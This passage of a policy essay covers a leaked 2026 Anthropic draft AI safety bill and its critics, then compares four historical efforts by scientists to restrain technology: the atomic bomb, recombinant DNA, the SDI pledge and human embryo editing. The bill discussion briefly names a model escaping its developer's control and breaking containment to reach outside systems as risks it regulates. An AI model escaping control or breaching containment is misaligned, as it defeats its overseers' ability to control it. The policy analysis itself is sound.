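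She will still need other people in the right posts. The incoming heads of some committees lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that lawmakers have not agreed which ideas belong in a final bill and that President Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats have about 259 and 56, so even if they all agreed, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

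### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can try to influence a law by writing the first draft. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. The bill's main restraint on developers was a 45-day court order that only the Commerce Department could request. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a court could grant the order only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill would also require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular outside evaluation.

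Several objections to the draft bill concern clauses that are easy to miss. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding. The draft would require the court to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it would not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The Commerce Department would have no power to define what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules fell behind the technology.

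Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft as based on ideas the company had promoted for months. He said the thresholds came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation somewhere. The draft also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. This was a big improvement, thezvi agreed, but he objected that the attack on Hugging Face would fall below the thresholds. That is a fair criticism of the power to block models, but a separate clause required companies to report when a model broke containment and reached outside systems.

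Anthropic had reason to fear abuse. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Wiblin suggested also letting state attorneys general ask the court for an order. This would stop a passive Commerce Secretary from blocking action alone without giving a hostile president new power. Anthropic's promised revisions did not go as far as his proposal.

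The dispute also bears on the charge that a small network controls the debate. Philanthropists who worry about AI fund several of the groups that attacked the draft. Astralis, for example, funds part of Bullock's institute. If shared funders made everyone in the network agree, we would expect these groups to have defended the company most sympathetic to their concerns.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed much stronger legislation, including risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors and a way to pace the whole industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that government could block unsafe models and that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit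 CivAI thought this would still allow progress to accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project warned that approving models one at a time could give dangerous work official approval, since nobody knows how to judge the risk reliably.

Bullock had at first called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He also praised Amodei's essay, but said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did none of what the essay described. He proposed that someone write the strong bill and see whether Anthropic supports it. Trahan could do so in January. Her revised FRONTIER Act already includes audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new models, and it would leave states free to go further, as Amodei says he wants.

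## When scientists tried to redirect a technology: four historical cases

Nobody can yet tell whether Congress will pass a strong law on AI, or whether such a law would work. It is easier to see what scientists achieved in earlier attempts to restrain a technology, because decades have passed. Four of the best-known attempts concerned the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA, missile defence in space and the editing of human embryos. They differ in what share of the relevant experts took part, what positions those experts held, what restraint would have meant giving up, whether rivals would have held back too, and what changed.

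### The atomic bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to The New York Review of Books, an Allied intelligence team reached Strasbourg in late 1944 and found evidence that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, left before Christmas. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

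Rotblat's colleagues stayed for various reasons, according to *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). Some were curious whether the theory was right, and others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that some meant to wait for the first test and then perhaps leave. The test took place three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so leaving then would have made no difference.

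Security officials also kept Rotblat from setting an example. They threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, and he agreed to say that he wanted to be closer to his family in Europe. Colleagues who might have followed him would not have known that he had resigned over the bomb.

Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were better organised. In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) reasoned in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. They expected other countries to need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

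The committee thought a surprise attack was probably a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, an attack would destroy the trust they needed to do so. If they could not, an arms race would start as soon as the world saw the bomb, and the United States should put off that day to increase its lead. But the two arguments support different policies. Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of other countries to win an agreement, whereas the United States would have had to keep the bomb secret to lengthen its lead.

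Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of four scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, then considered a demonstration and replied that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (quoted in Ptak, 2008). The panel was smaller than Franck's committee, but officials listened to it. Its answer was also the one they wanted, since the committee it advised had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

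Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, next tried a petition to President Truman. The first version asked him to rule out using the bomb in the current phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. Szilard softened it to win more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, accepted that the bomb might be used if Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused them. Its 70 signers included Szilard and the eminent physicist Eugene Wigner, but 22 had titles such as junior chemist or research assistant.

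These 70 were a large share of the laboratory. Its director, Farrington Daniels, polled the scientists in the same month, and about two-thirds of those eligible voted. Since 150 people voted, roughly 225 must have been eligible, and 70 is 31 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the poll left out one section whose staff could sign the petition. Still, the signers probably exceeded the 25 per cent that tipped the groups in Centola's experiment. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these results:

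| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 2% |

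About 85 per cent wanted something short of immediate full use. But nobody had defined a "military demonstration in Japan", and some voters may have pictured an attack on a military base. Arthur Compton, who had asked for the poll and also sat on the panel of four, told the army that the military demonstration was strongly favoured and was also his own preference. An official who wanted to drop the bomb could read the poll as support, since 61 per cent had chosen an option that began with military use in Japan.

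General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held the petition back until August. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. The signers could not have forced a hearing by threatening to stop work, because the Chicago laboratory had largely finished its part of the project, so L in the equation for a threat to resign was close to zero. A refusal to work at Los Alamos might have caused delay, but Oppenheimer did not allow the petition to circulate there.

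Officials later drew up lists of the signers, sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important", and often noted when a signer had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

The government wanted to end the war quickly, and its leaders expected restraint to lead to more American deaths. Competition does not explain the scientists' failure, because no other country had a bomb in the summer of 1945. Many of the same scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge, when they could speak openly and lobby legislators who had not made up their minds. In 1946 they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, though the commission went on to build many more bombs.

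### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a much simpler way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and soon many laboratories could do such work.

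The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the dangers. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to write guidelines.

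Eleven people were a tiny share of the world's molecular biologists, but they were exceptionally well placed. Cohen and Boyer had invented the method, and James Watson had helped discover the structure of DNA. Cohen also controlled the supply of the small ring of DNA he used to carry genes into bacteria. Other laboratories wanted it, and he asked recipients to agree not to use it for the most worrying experiments. No breach of the moratorium is known.

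In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger. These precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, argued for using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants still wanted to put off a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

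Not everyone at the meeting wanted rules. Watson had signed the letter but now thought the moratorium should simply end. Lawyers may have helped settle the matter on the last evening, when they explained to the scientists how they might be liable if someone in a laboratory fell ill. Fear of lawsuits and legislation therefore contributed to even this famous example of self-restraint.

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Researchers who ignored them risked losing their grants, so a norm that had been voluntary now carried a penalty. The rules did not bind private companies, and academics did not always obey them. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a carrier for DNA before the NIH had certified it. They were racing to copy the gene for insulin, a valuable prize, and even a short wait could have set them back.

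Earlier, scientists had lost little by waiting. The moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, and Genentech, the first well-known company to use the method, was not founded until 1976. Their main competitors were other academics, who had all agreed to wait and depended on the same few public funders. In terms of the two payoff tables, each scientist preferred to hold back as long as the others did.

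Berg doubted that scientists could easily repeat the achievement. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he recalled that most of the researchers at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many geneticists now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

The organisers had also made agreement easier by keeping biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda and concentrating on laboratory accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that treating the problem as one of containment helped researchers keep control of their field. Leaving out weapons was a serious omission, because Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme, which went on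 to use genetic engineering.

Supporters of Asilomar can reply that the meeting would have settled nothing if it had tried to settle every question. But outsiders were capable of judging the risks. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After months of hearings the board let the research continue, with a few safeguards beyond those the NIH required.

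The moratorium and the guidelines changed which experiments biologists did, in what order and under which safeguards. The change was mostly temporary. Experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated, and the NIH relaxed its rules repeatedly from the late 1970s. Relaxing them was reasonable, but it meant that the scientists never had to give up a valuable line of research for good.

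### The pledge against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, particle beams and interceptors, some of them in space. Many physicists thought SDI could not work and would speed up the arms race. In 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two young physicists at Cornell University, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from scientists who would refuse SDI funding.

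The text, reproduced by the American Physical Society, committed signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". It aimed to deny the programme the labour of individual scientists. It also aimed to deny it legitimacy, because the signers thought the government wanted well-known universities involved partly to win over Congress.

Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, Kogut said that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. That share is far above any proposed critical mass, and the signers had promised to act, not just expressed an opinion.

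For most of them, though, keeping the promise required little sacrifice. James Ionson, who ran SDI's university research, said that the vast majority of signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the signatures support him. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by September 1985, while engineers were less willing. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his department's faculty had shown interest in SDI contracts.

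Signing could be riskier for scientists with Pentagon funding. At his confirmation hearing, Donald Hicks, the defence official in charge of research, told senators he was not keen to fund scientists who openly rejected the department's aims. Staff at government and industrial laboratories had even less freedom, because some could not refuse SDI work without resigning. More than 1,600 of them instead signed an open letter in June 1986 asking the Senate to slow the programme's growth. The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' under the gun* notes that many of these signers were working on SDI.

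The pledge failed as a boycott. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that SDI's university office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them, so the pledge would have had to deter more than nine in ten applicants before any grant went unclaimed. Google had trouble replacing the engineers who objected to Project Maven, but SDI had plenty of other applicants. Some of them cared little about missiles. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* describes a Cornell engineer who used SDI money for his research on growing semiconductor crystals.

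The pledge might still have worked as a way of persuading Congress. Physics Today's *SDI* compares the money the administration requested with what Congress approved:

| Fiscal year | Requested | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $2.0 billion | $1.6 billion | 81% |
| 1986 | $4.0 billion | $3.1 billion | 78% |
| 1987 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | 65% |

Congress cut the 1985 request by a fifth before the pledge existed, so physicists cannot claim credit for all of the later cuts. Funding also kept rising, almost doubling in 1986 and growing by about a fifth in 1987 (Hildreth, 1987, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*). At most, the campaign helped slow the growth.

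The timing is consistent with the scientists having had some influence. In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, objected that SDI's budget had grown faster than its technology had progressed. The two senators who organised this objection also presented the letter from the 1,600 laboratory scientists.

Other pressures also favored cutting SDI's budget. The federal deficit was large, a new law required spending cuts, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had raised doubts about any plan that relied on frequent launches. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that when a Senate committee cut the 1987 request, its members mentioned both the budget and growing doubts about whether SDI was feasible. Physicists had probably helped create those doubts, but they could have done so without a pledge, by publishing technical criticism. Separating the pledge's effect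 from that of technical criticism would require comparing what individual senators believed before and after they heard from the signers.

A survey commissioned by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, shows how far the signers' position differed from ordinary opinion among physicists. A polling firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. They opposed deploying such a system by 62 to 23 per cent but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. Congress ended up close to this position and paid for research but not deployment. A legislature short of money would have found the same compromise attractive, so the outcome does not show that physicists swayed Congress.

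The United States never built Reagan's shield. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration renamed the programme and concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles. The pledge may have had a more direct effect on universities. *Discursive Choices* treats it as a challenge to the way academics did military research.

### Editing human embryos

Biologists call a change to an early embryo's DNA heritable because the person who grows from that embryo can pass it to their children. Making such changes became practical after 2012, when researchers showed that a bacterial system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, brought together a small group in California to discuss the consequences. Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, both attended. In March, Berg, Baltimore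 and 16 others published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged using the technique to make babies for the time being.

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, convened by American, British and Chinese academies, declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable gene editing in people until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Nobody has counted what share of the relevant scientists accepted this norm, but open opposition was rare. The norm became less strict in 2017, when a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions and oversight.

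In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls, aiming to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. The editing was medically unnecessary because clinics could already prevent the father from infecting a child by washing his sperm. Some of the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects people, so nobody could be sure they would work. A third edited child was born in 2019.

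He Jiankui claimed that his work met the conditions of the 2017 report, but most experts disagreed. His claim illustrates a risk of replacing a flat ban with a conditional one, because an eager researcher can decide for himself that he meets the conditions. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade clinics to implant genetically altered embryos but carried no clear criminal penalty.

Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some urged him to stop, but none of them alerted the public. In the equation for enforcement, both the chance of detection and the expected penalty were therefore low. A norm of this kind can also fail when nearly everyone follows it. Suppose 1,000 teams in the world are able to edit an embryo, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back in a given year. The chance that all of them do so is

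0.999^1000 ≈ 37 per cent.

Persuading another hundred teams to sign a statement would hardly improve the chance that every team holds back. With only six teams of the same reliability, that chance would be 99.4 per cent, which is one advantage of a technology that few organisations can afford. But those six might also gain more by defecting, and if each were only 90 per cent reliable, the chance would fall to 53 per cent.

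Scientists and governments reacted strongly to the births. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Since 2021, anyone who implants an edited embryo in China can face up to seven years in prison in serious circumstances. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but Russia's health ministry called such work premature and he did not go ahead.

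Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of the practice, but the ban depends on a clause in spending bills that Congress has to renew. The organisers of a third summit, held in London in 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

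So far restraint has required little sacrifice, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Commercial interest could change that. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. That November the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman and the cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong were backing Preventive, a start-up that wants to find out whether heritable editing can be made safe. The company says it will not proceed to a pregnancy unless its research shows that the method is safe, but this does not specify who would make that judgement.

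### The cases compared

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | SDI | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 70 signers, perhaps 31% of one laboratory | 11 signers, then almost the whole field | 57% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments | Nearly all leading researchers, though nobody has counted |
| Their position | Advisers whom officials could ignore | Inventors of the method, with the main funder's support | Mostly academics the programme could replace | Leaders of the field and national academies |
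| Cost of restraint | A longer war, in the government's view | Months of delay | The president's favourite defence programme | Low for most patients |
| Would rivals hold back? | None had a bomb yet, but the Soviet Union soon would | Yes, at first | Other applicants did not | All but one known team |
| What changed | Not the bomb's use | The order of experiments and their safeguards | Possibly the speed of growth | Three births, then stricter laws |

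The size of the group does not predict the result. Eleven biologists achieved more than the 6,500 signers of the SDI pledge did, and perhaps a third of the Chicago scientists could not get a petition to the president. The group's position and how much it asked others to give up fit the results better. The biologists had the support of the agency that funded the work, and they asked for only a short delay. Similarly, governments agreed to limit CFCs when doing so cost industry little. Numbers still mattered in the biologists' case, because the moratorium would have been useless if most laboratories had ignored it.

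Frontier AI partly resembles each case. Developers need their researchers more than the army needed Szilard in July 1945, and a training run costing billions of dollars is much harder to hide than an embryo transfer. But developers stand to lose far more from a delay than the biologists of 1974 did, and AI researchers work for competing companies.

The four cases differ from one another in dozens of ways, so they could support many other explanations. They also cannot show how often scientists succeed, because they are all famous. People remember Asilomar because it worked and the Franck Report because of what happened at Hiroshima, but an appeal that scientists quietly dropped, or a dangerous project that somebody talked a colleague out of, leaves little trace.

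A fairer test would follow every public call for restraint in a field, whatever its outcome. It would include the flu researchers who in January 2012 paused experiments on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and resumed them a year later. It would also include cases that are still unresolved. In December 2024, for example, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be reversed left to right and might therefore escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of them had been working towards creating such bacteria. Researchers could record now who holds which position and what each would give up, before they know whether the warning has worked.
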